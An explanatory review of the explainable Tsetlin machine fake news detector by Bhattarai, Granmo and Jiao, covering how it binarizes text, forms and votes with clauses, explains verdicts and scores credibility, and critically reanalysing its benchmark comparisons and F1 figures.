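# The explainable Tsetlin machine for fake news detection by Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao

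## How does the Tsetlin machine decide whether an article is fake?

Fake news detection is a text classification task in which a program labels a news article as true or fake. By 2021 the most accurate programs were deep neural networks, which turn an article into long lists of numbers that people can't read as reasons for the label. *Explainable Tsetlin Machine Framework for Fake News Detection with Credibility Score Assessment* (Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, 2022; preprint 2021) proposed a detector that instead uses readable rules of the form "the article contains this word and lacks that one". The detector is based on the Tsetlin machine, a method Granmo invented in 2018.

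Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao wanted a detector that needs only the text of an article, not the likes, retweets and user profiles that some earlier systems relied on. They also wanted people to be able to inspect both the whole model and any single verdict. They go too far when they write that, to their knowledge, no earlier research had addressed interpretability in fake news detection. Their own reference list includes dEFEND, a 2019 system that Shu and colleagues presented under the heading "Explainable Fake News Detection".

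The articles come from FakeNewsNet, a public collection with labels from two fact-checking websites. The PolitiFact set covers US politics up to 2017 and has 563 real and 391 fake articles (41% fake). The GossipCop set covers entertainment news and has 15,338 real and 4,895 fake articles (24% fake).

### From article to true/false inputs

A Tsetlin machine accepts only true/false inputs, so Bhattarai and colleagues first had to convert the text to that form. They removed hyperlinks, punctuation, emojis and stop words (very common words such as "the"), split the rest into words and lemmatized them, replacing inflected forms with dictionary forms (so "building" became "build"). They then fixed a vocabulary of 20,000 words for PolitiFact and 25,000 for GossipCop. They tried choosing these words by frequency and by a chi-squared test, which favours words whose presence is associated with the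 label, and reported whichever gave better results.

An article becomes a vector $X = (x_1, \ldots, x_o)$, in which $x_k$ is 1 if word $k$ of the vocabulary occurs in the article and 0 if it does not. Each word gives two literals: a plain literal, $x_k$, which is true when the word is present, and a negated literal, $\neg x_k = 1 - x_k$, which is true when it is absent. A vocabulary of 20,000 words therefore gives 40,000 literals, exactly half of which are true of any given article. For example, if an article contains 300 different vocabulary words, 300 plain literals and 19,700 negated literals are true of it.

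*Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* (Berge, Granmo, Tveit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this way of feeding text to a Tsetlin machine. Its example rule assigns a medical text to the category "Allergy" if the words "rash", "reaction" and "penicillin" all occur in it. Rules could also require a word to be absent.

### Clauses and votes

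A rule of this kind is a clause: a set of literals joined by AND. The clause is satisfied only when every one of its literals is true of the article. With true as 1 and false as 0, AND is the same as multiplication, so a clause $C_j$ with the literal set $L_j$ has the output

$$C_j(X) = \prod_{l_k \in L_j} l_k.$$

A single false literal makes the product zero, however many of the others match.

The detector has two banks of clauses, one for the class "fake" and one for the class "true". In each bank, half the clauses have positive polarity and vote for the class when satisfied. The other half have negative polarity and vote against it. Unsatisfied clauses abstain. For a bank of $m$ clauses the vote sum is

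$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \, C_j(X),$$

where $p_j$ is +1 for a clause of positive polarity and −1 for a clause of negative polarity. The article goes to the class with the larger vote sum. To invent some figures: if 90 satisfied clauses vote for "fake" and 30 against it, while 40 vote for "true" and 65 against it, the vote sums are 60 and −25, and the verdict is fake. Each satisfied clause casts one vote, so a clause of two literals counts for as much as a clause of fifty.

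Voting among clauses can capture patterns that are out of reach for a method with one fixed weight per word. The usual demonstration is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Four clauses are enough:

$$v = x_1(1 - x_2) + x_2(1 - x_1) - x_1x_2 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2).$$

Each product is one clause, and $1 - x_k$ is the negated literal. With a single bank of clauses, the machine compares $v$ with a threshold instead of comparing two vote sums. It outputs 1 if $v$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. If exactly one of the two words occurs, one positive clause is satisfied, so $v$ is +1 and the output is 1. If both words occur, or neither does, one negative clause is satisfied, so $v$ is −1 and the output is 0. Logistic regression on the same two inputs cannot reproduce these outputs, because its weight on $x_1$ shifts the prediction in the same direction whatever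 the value of $x_2$.

In *The Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo (2018) showed that the machine can find these clauses from data. He gave it examples with irrelevant inputs and partly corrupted labels, and all four were among the 20 clauses it learned. Its mean accuracy on clean test data was 99.3%, while logistic regression got 49.8%, about the same as guessing. This matters for news text because whether a word counts towards "fake" or "true" can depend on which other words appear with it.

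### How training forms the clauses

The machine learns its clauses instead of having them written by hand. Every literal in every clause has its own Tsetlin automaton, a small counter that M. L. Tsetlin devised in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The counter has $2N$ states, and the literal is included in the clause only when the counter is in one particular half of them. A reward moves the counter deeper into its current half, while a penalty moves it a step towards the middle and eventually across. Granmo starts each counter next to the middle, on a random side, so early articles can flip it easily, but later a flip takes repeated penalties.

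The machine trains on one labelled article at a time and adjusts its counters through three kinds of feedback. The feedback probabilities depend on a setting called $s$.

| Feedback | When it applies | What moves | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type Ia | The clause should match the article, and does | True literals, one step towards inclusion | $(s-1)/s$ |
| Type Ib | The clause should match the article, and does not | All literals, one step towards exclusion | $1/s$ |
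| Type II | The clause should not match the article, but does | False literals outside the clause, one step towards inclusion | 1 |

Bhattarai and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Building a wall on the U.S-Mexico border will take literally years", labelled "true news". They reduce it to five words: "build", "wall", "U.S-Mexico", "take" and "years". These words and their negations make ten literals, of which the plain ones are true and the negated ones false. Three clauses from the bank for "true" then get feedback.

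The first clause has positive polarity and consists of "build", "wall" and "years". All three words appear in the sentence, so the clause is satisfied and votes correctly. Type Ia feedback then pushes every true literal towards inclusion, and after enough repetitions "take" and "U.S-Mexico" join the clause. The clause now describes this sentence more exactly and will match fewer others.

Another positive clause initially requires "build", "wall" and "years" to be present and "take" and "U.S-Mexico" to be absent. The article contains both "take" and "U.S-Mexico", so the clause fails to match it when it should. In the paper's account, Type Ib feedback then removes the two negated literals. But in Granmo's probability tables, Type Ib feedback weakens every included literal at the same rate, so it also weakens "build" and "wall". These correct words recover because the clause matches again once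 both negated literals are gone, and Type Ia feedback then restores the true literals.

The last clause consists of "build", "take" and "years" and has negative polarity, so it votes against "true". It matches the sentence, so its vote is wrong. Type II feedback moves the false literals towards inclusion, since any one of them would stop the match. With "not wall" added, for example, the clause no longer matches this sentence but can still match fake articles about building something else. In the paper's illustration, all the negated literals end up in the clause, which can then never match anything because it requires "build" to be both present and absent. Granmo's rules allow this when several counters cross the middle at the same step. Otherwise, the feedback ends when the first literal enters, because Type II applies only to satisfied clauses. Type Ib feedback from later fake articles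 can clear a contradictory clause.

The example has only ten literals, but in the real detector the sentence would also make thousands of negated literals true, one for each vocabulary word it lacks. Type Ia feedback pushes those into the clause as strongly as the words that do occur. Only other articles counteract this, because they contain some of those words and so fail the clause.

### The margin T and the sensitivity s

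Without some brake, all the clauses could crowd onto the commonest pattern. The voting margin $T$ prevents this by making feedback rarer as the vote sum improves. For an article of the bank's own class, each clause gets feedback with probability

$$\frac{T - \max(-T, \min(T, v))}{2T}.$$

At $T = 200$, the probability of feedback is 1 when the vote sum is −200 or lower, one half at 0, one quarter at 100, and zero at 200 or higher. An article whose vote sum has reached 200 therefore no longer changes the bank, and clauses that would otherwise have learned its patterns can learn rarer ones. For articles of the opposite class, the sign of $v$ flips and the feedback types swap roles, so training pushes the vote sum down towards −200.

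The sensitivity $s$ controls how detailed the clauses become. At $s = 25$, Type Ia feedback moves a true literal towards inclusion in a clause with probability 0.96, while Type Ib moves literals towards exclusion with probability 0.04, so long clauses can survive even if they rarely match. As a rule of thumb, the machine keeps patterns more frequent than $1/s$, here 4%. Training uses three quarters of PolitiFact's fake articles, or about 293, and 4% of that is about a dozen. A combination of words that recurs in a dozen fake stories can therefore be enough to sustain a clause. This estimate is calculated from the published settings and assumes the rule applies within a class; Bhattarai and colleagues do not give the figure.

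In *Classification*, a chapter of his textbook, Granmo (2022) calculates the exact effect of $s$ for the simplest case, one literal with a four-state counter. The literal is true of 10% of the articles in a class. The counter spends 4% of its time on the "include" side when $s = 1$ and 87% when $s = 15$. The literal is equally common in the other class, so it doesn't help predict the label. A high $s$ preserves rare patterns but can also add uninformative literals to clauses, so a word's presence in a clause is weaker evidence than it seems that the word separates fake articles from true ones.

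The same analysis shows that the counters keep moving as long as feedback arrives, so learning leads to a probability distribution over possible clauses rather than one fixed set. The rules printed after the last round of training show only the clauses the machine had at that moment.

Granmo argued in 2018 that this learning process finds a formula of optimal accuracy with probability arbitrarily close to one, but he only sketched a proof of that final step. According to *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions* (Zhang, Jiao and Granmo, 2026), the first full proofs came later and covered functions of a single bit, and XOR of two bits when the training data contain no errors. These functions have far fewer inputs than the 20,000 words used for fake news detection.

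### Settings and scale

For the fake news experiments, Bhattarai and colleagues used 10,000 clauses, $T = 200$, $s = 25$ and 200 epochs (passes through the training articles). They trained on a random 75% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

A single clause is easy to read, but the whole model is large. With PolitiFact's 20,000 words, each clause can include any of 40,000 literals, and each literal needs its own automaton, so 10,000 clauses need 400 million automata. With GossipCop's 25,000 words, the number rises to 500 million. The true figures may be twice as high, because users of the group's own software set the number of clauses per class, as the examples on ecosyste.ms' *pyTsetlinMachine* page show. If 10,000 is also a per-class figure, the PolitiFact model has 20,000 clauses and 800 million automata. The paper doesn't make clear which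 is right, but either way, training has to set the states of at least 400 million automata from about 715 PolitiFact articles.

Each automaton takes little memory. In his experiment on handwritten digits, Granmo gave each one 256 states, which fit in a single byte, so 400 million of them take up about 400 megabytes. After training, the model needs only one bit per automaton, to record whether the literal is in or out, so it shrinks to about 50 megabytes. Classifying an article then takes only bit comparisons and a count.

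### What the word vector leaves out

The Tsetlin machine works on a record of which words occur in an article. "The senator accused the lobbyist of fraud" and "The lobbyist accused the senator of fraud" give the same vector, as would any other arrangement of those words. The record also leaves out how often a word occurs, so one mention of "rumor" counts the same as thirty. Lemmatization removes the difference between "somebody built a wall" and "somebody is building a wall." A clause can combine several words, but it doesn't capture whether they appeared in the same sentence or far apart in the article.

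The detector has no access to outside facts either. Bhattarai and colleagues divide the field into knowledge-based systems, which check claims against external sources, and style-based systems, which look for features of the writing. They note that fake news may describe real events in support of a false claim, and that new stories quickly make older text obsolete. Changing "years" to "days" in the sentence about the border wall would make the claim absurd, but it would change only two of the detector's inputs, and the effect on the verdict would depend on how those two words were distributed over the fake and true articles in the training set.

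## How does it explain a verdict, and what does the credibility score measure?

A complete explanation of one verdict would list every clause the article satisfied, with each clause's words and the side it voted for. That list would be long. In one of the paper's examples the vote sums are 124 and −177, so the article must have satisfied at least 301 clauses. Bhattarai and colleagues therefore offer shorter explanations. Their global explanation, which covers what the whole model has learned, is a set of word counts. They propose the credibility score as the local explanation, which covers a single verdict, and they also search the clauses for selected words from two test articles.

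### Word counts as a global explanation

For each class, Bhattarai and colleagues counted how many clauses contain each literal, and they printed the ten most frequent plain words and the ten most frequent negated ones. The first three of each are:

| Clauses for | Plain words | Negated words |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, fake | trump 297, said 290, comment 112 | candidate 529, debate 413, civil 410 |
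| PolitiFact, true | congress 136, tax 104, support 70 | trump 1,252, profession 1,226, navigate 1,223 |
| GossipCop, fake | source 357, insider 152, rumors 86 | stream 794, aggregate 767, bold 723 |
| GossipCop, true | season 150, show 103, series 79 | insider 918, source 802, hollywood 802 |

Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, had already proposed a measure of this kind, because reading thousands of clauses one at a time is impractical. They score the importance of word $k$ for a class as

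$$g[k] = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j \text{ positive}} \mathbf{1}[x_k \in L_j],$$

which is the number of positive clauses that include the word, divided by the number of clauses $m$. They skip the negative clauses because those describe the other class. Bhattarai and colleagues print raw counts and don't make clear whether they skipped them too.

They warn against reading too much into any single entry. The high count for "trump" doesn't mean that all news about Trump is fake, and one word usually can't produce an accurate verdict, because the literals in a clause work jointly. They also write that most of the clauses captured "trump" in plain or negated form, which is hard to square with their own numbers. The two printed counts add up to 1,549. That is 15% of 10,000 clauses, or 31% if the table covers only the positive half. (These percentages are calculations from the published counts and assume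 one trained model with 10,000 clauses in total.)

Word counts also don't show which words occur together, which is what distinguishes a clause from a word list. The table would look the same whether "trump" and "said" shared 200 clauses or none. Bhattarai and colleagues summarize the learned clauses but print none in full. The only full clauses in the paper are made-up examples about the border wall.

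Clause length may be one reason. Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023), who include Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, acknowledge in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* that machines with many clauses tend to learn long ones, which are harder to interpret. Their 8,000-clause machine for sorting BBC sports articles by topic averaged 44 literals per clause. When they discouraged clauses of more than 32 literals, the average fell below three and accuracy rose from 94.1% to 98.2%. A fake news detector with rules short enough to print therefore looks feasible, though sports topics are probably easier to identify than fake news.

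### Why most of the words are negated

In the PolitiFact list for true news, the ten negated words appear 12,027 times in total and the ten plain words 673 times. Bhattarai and colleagues consider this a strength because the machine can describe a class by the words its articles lack as well as the words they contain.

The imbalance comes largely from the input, because any one text uses a tiny part of the vocabulary. In three of the text datasets used in *The Sparse Tsetlin Machine* (Østby, Brambo and Glimsdal, 2024), fewer than 0.5% of the entries were non-zero. A clause that matches a text therefore has far more negated literals to pick up than plain ones. The negated ones are also more likely to stay, because a clause that requires a rare word fails on almost every article, while one that forbids it loses very few matches.

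This makes the negated counts hard to interpret. In the clauses for true news, "not trump" appears 1,252 times and "not profession" 1,226 times. The first presumably rules out many fake articles. If few articles of either kind contain "profession", which seems likely, the second rules out almost none and remains only because too little in training counted against it. Yet the two counts are nearly equal. The top ten counts range only from 1,252 down to 1,152, which suggests that many more negated words have counts just below these.

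The mix of plain and negated words also depends on the training settings. In *Exploring State Space and Reasoning by Elimination in Tsetlin Machines*, Kadhim, Granmo and colleagues (2024) trained a machine on film reviews and counted the literals in 50 positive clauses. With sensitivity $s = 1$ and voting margin $T = 256$, they found 1,578 negated words and no plain ones, and accuracy was 89.4%. With $s = 50$ and $T = 8$, there were 59 plain words and no negated ones, and accuracy was 55.2%. They changed both settings together, so we can't tell the two effects apart, and they give no counts for the fake news detector's combination of a high $s$ with a high $T$. But retraining the detector with other settings could well give a different-looking explanation from the same articles.

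The most accurate machine in that experiment had rules that consisted entirely of absences, which are hard to read. *A Relational Tsetlin Machine with Applications to Natural Language Understanding* (2021) acknowledges that negated literals make rules more precise but "less readable", and gives an example rule about a person's whereabouts with two plain conditions and ten negated ones. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) ban negated words during a preliminary training stage and get rules such as "parliament AND election", although their final classifier still uses negation.

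### The comparison with ELI5 and LIME

The 2021 preprint by Bhattarai and colleagues has the word counts and the credibility score but no comparison with other explanation methods. They added a comparison with two existing tools, ELI5 and LIME, in the 2022 conference version.

ELI5, short for "Explain Like I'm 5", is a Python package for inspecting trained models. For a linear classifier it can display the weight on each word, which is a global explanation of that classifier. ELI5's *Overview* doesn't list the Tsetlin machine among its supported libraries. Bhattarai and colleagues print weights such as 1.779 for "trump" and 4.343 for "source", which look like those of a separate linear model trained on the same articles, but they don't name the model.

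Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao find most of ELI5's words similar to the machine's. Of the 40 words in ELI5's four top-ten lists, 22 exactly match words in the machine's plain-word lists, with seven out of ten matching for each fake class and four out of ten for each true class. Some others nearly match, such as "claims" and "claim". For true PolitiFact news, three more of ELI5's words ("economy", "reform" and "iraq") appear negated in the machine's clauses for fake news, where their absence counts towards "fake".

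With vocabularies of 20,000 words or more, that much overlap can't be chance. The two models evidently learned many of the same regularities in the articles. But the overlap doesn't show that the word counts describe how the Tsetlin machine reaches its verdicts, because two models can use the same words and combine them differently.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one prediction at a time and works with any classifier. It makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random and records the probability $f(z)$ that the classifier gives each copy $z$. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$, limited to a handful of words, by minimising

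$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights in $g$ are the explanation: they estimate how much each word pushed this prediction up or down. The method is post-hoc, since $g$ is an approximation built afterwards and takes no part in the classifier's decision. Ribeiro and colleagues also caution that words that matter across a whole model may not matter for a particular text, and the reverse.

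Bhattarai and colleagues ran LIME on one test article from each dataset. The PolitiFact article describes how Sarah Palin's administration in Alaska tried to sell a jet bought by the previous governor. The classifier that LIME examined gave the article a probability of 0.63 for true and 0.37 for fake. LIME chose 15 words, none with a weight above 0.01. Bhattarai and colleagues used the Tsetlin machine's clauses only to look up how many times they had captured each of those words. The paper doesn't name the classifier here either, so readers can't tell whether it was the Tsetlin machine or some other model.

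The counts for the six words on the fake side, including "sold" (1,145) and "jet" (1,142), total 6,419. Those for the nine words on the true side, including "percent" (366) and "oil" (259), total 2,310. Someone who took these counts as the reasons for the verdict would expect the label "fake", but the verdict is "true". For the GossipCop article, about a system that generates pictures of celebrities, the totals are 4,636 for fake and 7,709 for true, which agrees with the classifier's 0.85 for true.

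The PolitiFact mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because word counts are not votes. Suppose that 1,000 clauses contain both "jet" and "plane". They add 2,000 to the word counts but can cast at most 1,000 votes. If each of them also requires the word "congress", which this article may well lack, they cast none. A proper local count would include only clauses that the article satisfies. Blakely and Granmo had published exactly such a formula two years earlier:

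$$l[k, X] = \sum_{j \text{ positive},\; x_k \in L_j} C_j(X).$$

The formula doesn't require altered copies of the article or a second model, which is the main advantage an interpretable classifier should have over LIME. Bhattarai and colleagues didn't report these counts for either article.

The counts that are reported also conflict with the paper's global lists. "Sold" has a count of 1,145 for fake news, although "trump", the most frequent plain word in the clauses for fake PolitiFact news, has only 297. On GossipCop, "video" has 44 in the list of plain words for true news and 767 in the later count. The paper doesn't explain the difference. For PolitiFact, the later counts may include negated literals, which have counts of similar size in the global lists. Many of the 1,142 clauses counted for "jet" would then require the word to be absent, and an article containing "jet" could satisfy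 none of those. But negated literals can't fully explain the difference, since "USA" has 1,020 on GossipCop, more than any plain or negated word in the global lists for that dataset.

### From vote sums to a credibility score

To produce the credibility score, Bhattarai and colleagues take the vote sums for the two classes and, instead of just picking the larger, put their difference through a logistic function:

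$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(v_F - v_T)}}.$$

Here $v_F$ is the vote sum for fake, $v_T$ is the vote sum for true, and $k$ is a number chosen by the user that sets how steeply the score rises. A tie gives 0.5. The paper works through two articles with $k = 0.012$. The first has vote sums of 43 for fake and −47 for true, a margin of 90, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.08}} \approx 0.75.$$

The paper prints 0.74, apparently by cutting off the later digits. The second has 124 and −177, a margin of 301, and scores 0.97.

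Both articles get the verdict "fake", and the second is more clearly fake than the first, but Bhattarai and colleagues call the second "more credible". A high credibility score therefore marks the stories that readers should believe least, the reverse of what most people would expect from the name. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the score as a measure of how "check-worthy" an article is, and on their conference slides they define credibility as "the classification confidence of the TM". The definition on the slides is the closest, but it holds only for articles labelled fake. When the machine is very sure that an article is true, $Q$ is close to 0, and the confidence in the verdict is $1 - Q$.

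The argument for the score doesn't match the formula. Bhattarai and colleagues argue from ratios that a vote of 10 to 1 should inspire more confidence than a vote of 2 to 1. But the formula uses the difference between the vote sums. With $k = 0.012$, a vote of 10 to 1 for fake (a margin of 9) scores 0.53, while a vote of 200 to 100 (a margin of 100) scores 0.77. The formula can therefore give the vote with the higher ratio a lower score. Ratios wouldn't have worked either, because vote sums can be negative, as both of the paper's worked examples show.

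The scores also depend on $k$, which Bhattarai and colleagues set to 0.012 for PolitiFact and 0.02 for GossipCop without explaining why. They contrast the Tsetlin machine's "more cautious and diverse" scores with those of XLNet, a large neural language model that gave most articles scores near the extremes. Some of that caution comes from the slope, which $k$ sets. With $k = 0.05$, the article that scored 0.75 would score 0.99. XLNet's scores could similarly be moved away from the extremes by dividing the difference between its two raw class outputs by a constant greater than 1 before converting it to a probability. The comparison would need a common rule for setting the slope to show that one model is more cautious than the other.

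A larger margin always gives a larger score, so the order of the articles doesn't depend on $k$. Ranking is therefore the most defensible use of the score. Bhattarai and colleagues recommend it so that fact-checkers with limited time can begin with the highest-scoring articles, though ranking by the raw margin would give the same order.

A fixed cut-off is a different matter. The paper suggests 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of

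$$v_F - v_T = \frac{\ln 4}{k},$$

or about 116 votes on PolitiFact and 69 on GossipCop. The same score thus stands for different amounts of evidence in the two datasets. According to the paper, the cut-off keeps around 300 of 400 fake articles on PolitiFact and around 2,800 of 4,895 on GossipCop. Those totals match the complete datasets, while a 25% test set would contain only about 98 and 1,224 fake articles. This suggests that Bhattarai and colleagues scored the training articles too, and training pushes the margin up on exactly those. They also don't report how many true articles score above 0.8. Without that number, a fact-checker can't tell how much of the shortlist would be false alarms.

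### Can the score be read as a probability?

A credibility score of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, means that an article has an 80% chance of being fake only if the score is calibrated, so that about 80% of the articles scoring 0.8 are fake. Bhattarai and colleagues report no test of this. Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* that the scores of ordinary classifiers generally have no direct probabilistic meaning until someone calibrates them. They used a variant of the Tsetlin machine with probabilistic clauses instead.

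Granmo and Jiao later returned to the question with other colleagues. Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, wrote that "a good probabilistic understanding is still missing" and derived a score from the training process itself. Let $p$ be the probability that an article with given words belongs to the class. Feedback that tends to raise its vote sum $v$ then arrives at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - v/T)\,p$, and feedback that tends to lower it at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + v/T)(1 - p)$. The vote sum should settle where the two rates are equal, which gives

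$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{v}{T}\right).$$

This score has no slope for the user to choose. Helin and colleagues preferred it to a logistic function because it follows from how the machine learns. When there are several classes, they divide the highest class score by the sum of all the class scores. Applied to the fake news examples with $T = 200$, their method gives about 0.61 and 0.93, compared with 0.75 and 0.97 from the credibility formula. (This is a calculation from the published vote sums. Helin and colleagues didn't analyse the fake news detector.)

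Helin and colleagues also tested their score in a simulation where the true probabilities were known, and the scores were close to those probabilities. On a standard set of 10,000 small test images, the machine was right 65% of the time overall but 93% of the time on the 1,231 images with a score of at least 0.6. The image test shows that higher scores go with fewer mistakes, which is weaker than calibration but more than the fake news paper shows for its own score. Because the clauses keep changing during training, any score built on vote sums depends partly on when training stops. Helin and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several epochs.

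## How good were the benchmark results?

Bhattarai and colleagues held out a quarter of each dataset for testing and measured how often the detector's classifications matched the fact-checkers' labels. In each of the five runs, they averaged the test scores over 50 "stable" epochs (they don't define "stable"), then averaged the runs. This is more cautious than reporting the best epoch.

Two other choices may have raised the scores slightly. Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao picked the better of their two vocabularies but don't mention using separate validation articles to do so. The chi-squared test also uses the labels, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they left the test articles out of it. If they didn't, the test articles' labels helped determine the vocabulary.

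The main scores appeared in the 2021 preprint and stayed the same in the 2022 version. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. F1 combines precision and recall for a single class. For the class "fake", precision is the share of articles labelled fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the model finds.

| Model | PolitiFact accuracy | GossipCop accuracy | PolitiFact F1 | GossipCop F1 |
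|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 0.871 | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.896 |
| XLNet | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa-MWSS | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| HAN | 0.837 | 0.742 | 0.860 | 0.672 |
| LIWC | 0.769 | 0.736 | 0.818 | 0.572 |
| Logistic regression | 0.642 | 0.648 | 0.633 | 0.646 |

LIWC counts words in psychological and linguistic categories, and HAN is a neural network that learns which words and sentences to weight most. RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet are larger networks that learned from huge amounts of general text before they were trained on fake news.

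According to the abstract, the Tsetlin machine beats previously published baselines by at least 5% in accuracy. The table doesn't support this, as BERT and XLNet are both more accurate than the Tsetlin machine. Without those two, the Tsetlin machine leads the best baseline by 3.4 percentage points on PolitiFact (HAN) and 3.9 points on GossipCop (RoBERTa-MWSS). The relative improvements, 4.1% and 4.9%, are also below 5%.

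### Baselines from other samples

The margins mean less than they seem to, because most of the baseline scores come from different sets of articles. The figures for LIWC, HAN, RST and CNN-text exactly match those in *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019), which used only articles with at least three user comments. The figures for logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes match those in *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the collection. RoBERTa-MWSS comes from *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News* (2020), which used equal numbers of real and fake articles. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that other papers had reported baseline results, but they don't mention that the samples differ.

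| Scores for | PolitiFact sample | GossipCop sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 954 articles, 41% fake | 20,233 articles, 24% fake |
| RST, LIWC, HAN, CNN-text | 415 articles, 65% fake | 5,816 articles, 38% fake |
| RoBERTa-MWSS | 606 articles, 50% fake | 3,092 articles, 50% fake |
| Logistic regression, SVM, naive Bayes | close to balanced (inferred) | close to balanced (inferred) |

The last row is an inference from the published scores. Suppose that a class makes up a share $q$ of the test articles, and a model has accuracy $A$ overall and precision $P$ and recall $R$ on that class. The model misses $q(1-R)$ of the articles and wrongly adds $qR(1/P - 1)$. Together these are all of its errors, $1 - A$, so

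$$q = \frac{1 - A}{1 + R/P - 2R}.$$

For logistic regression on GossipCop, Shu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.648, a precision of 0.675 and a recall of 0.619, which gives $q = 0.52$. Their SVM and naive Bayes figures give the same value. Shu and colleagues must therefore have tested on a roughly even mix of real and fake articles, although about three quarters of the GossipCop articles in their collection are real.

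The mix of real and fake stories determines the score a model can get without reading anything. A program that always answers "real" is right 75.8% of the time on the GossipCop data that Bhattarai and colleagues used, but only 50% of the time on the balanced sample behind the RoBERTa-MWSS score. RoBERTa-MWSS beat this program by 30 points, and the Tsetlin machine beat it by 8. The Tsetlin machine's 3.9-point lead over RoBERTa-MWSS therefore can't count as evidence in its favor. RoBERTa-MWSS isn't necessarily the better detector, though, since there is less room for improvement above 75.8% than above 50%.

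LIWC shows how much a change of sample can do. Zhou, Wu and Zafarani (2020), in *SAFE*, tested it on a version of GossipCop close to the full collection and got an accuracy of 0.836, ten points more than the 0.736 in the table above. Its recall was only 0.317, and by the formula above that figure describes the fake class. A method that missed two thirds of the fake stories thus came within a point of the Tsetlin machine's accuracy. (Zhou and colleagues also split the data by date, so the test conditions weren't identical.)

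These problems weaken the comparison with logistic regression most. Bhattarai and colleagues conclude that such classifiers "are not very effective", but the scores come from untuned models on a different mix of articles. Logistic regression is also easy to interpret because it has one weight per word, so it is the natural baseline for a method promoted as interpretable. The paper doesn't include results for it on the same splits and vocabulary as the Tsetlin machine.

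### Which class does the F1 score describe?

Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that BERT and XLNet are more accurate than their Tsetlin machine, but claim it has the best F1 overall. They argue that F1 is the fairer measure on GossipCop because real articles outnumber fake ones three to one. That depends on which class the F1 is calculated for, which they don't specify.

It is possible to work it out. In a two-class test, every error is a miss for one class and a false alarm for the other. So if $c$ is the share of test articles that belong to a class and get the right label, and $e$ is the share of all errors, then

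$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + e}, \qquad c = \frac{F_1\, e}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

On GossipCop the Tsetlin machine's accuracy is 0.842, so $e = 0.158$. An F1 of 0.896 then requires

$$c = \frac{0.896 \times 0.158}{2 \times 0.104} \approx 0.68.$$

Only 24% of the articles are fake, so a model can't correctly label 68% of all articles as fake. The F1 score must be for the class of real articles.

Always answering "real" scores an F1 of 0.86 on GossipCop when F1 is calculated for real news, the larger class. That would be higher than every other model's GossipCop F1 in the table, including BERT's 0.79 and XLNet's 0.78, despite finding no fake news. F1 for the larger class therefore doesn't correct for the imbalance, which was the reason for preferring F1.

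The same arithmetic gives the figure that a fact-checker would want. If 84.2% of all verdicts are right and 68.1% are correct verdicts of "real", the remaining 16.1% are correct verdicts of "fake", and the F1 for fake articles is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.161}{2 \times 0.161 + 0.158} \approx 0.67.$$

Out of 1,000 GossipCop articles, 242 would be fake. The detector would catch 161 of them and miss 81, or about a third. It would also wrongly flag 77 real articles, so about a third of the articles it flagged would be real.

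BERT's and XLNet's F1 scores can't be for a single class. To have an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.79 for one class, BERT would need correct verdicts for that class equal to 28% of the articles. The class can't be "fake", since only 24% of the articles are fake, or "real", since the other 57% of correct verdicts would then have to be fake articles. XLNet's figures lead to the same contradiction. Both models' scores do fit macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The Tsetlin machine's implied macro F1 is 0.78, level with both. HAN's 0.672 is for the fake class, because the formula for $q$ gives 38%, exactly the share of fake articles in the dEFEND sample. The GossipCop F1 column thus mixes at least three measures. On the measure used for HAN, the Tsetlin machine's 0.67 is a tie, though on a different sample.

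These values are calculated from the published figures. They assume that the test sets had the same class mix as the full data and treat each average as if it came from one run. They are also fairly sensitive to small changes in those figures. The paper gives the GossipCop F1 as 0.896 ± 0.004, and varying it within that range while holding accuracy fixed gives a fake-class F1 from 0.62 to 0.71 and a macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.80. The conclusion that 0.896 is the F1 for the real class doesn't depend on these details.

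Other evidence suggests that the Tsetlin machine's F1 scores are for real news. In their worked example, Bhattarai and colleagues code true news as $y = 1$, the value that usually marks the class an F1 describes. *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* (2022) lists the Tsetlin machine's F1 scores under real news. It also gives separate real-news and fake-news scores for SAFE, a detector by Zhou and colleagues that combines text and images. SAFE's accuracy on GossipCop is 0.838, almost the same as the Tsetlin machine's, but its F1 is 0.895 for real news and 0.643 for fake news.

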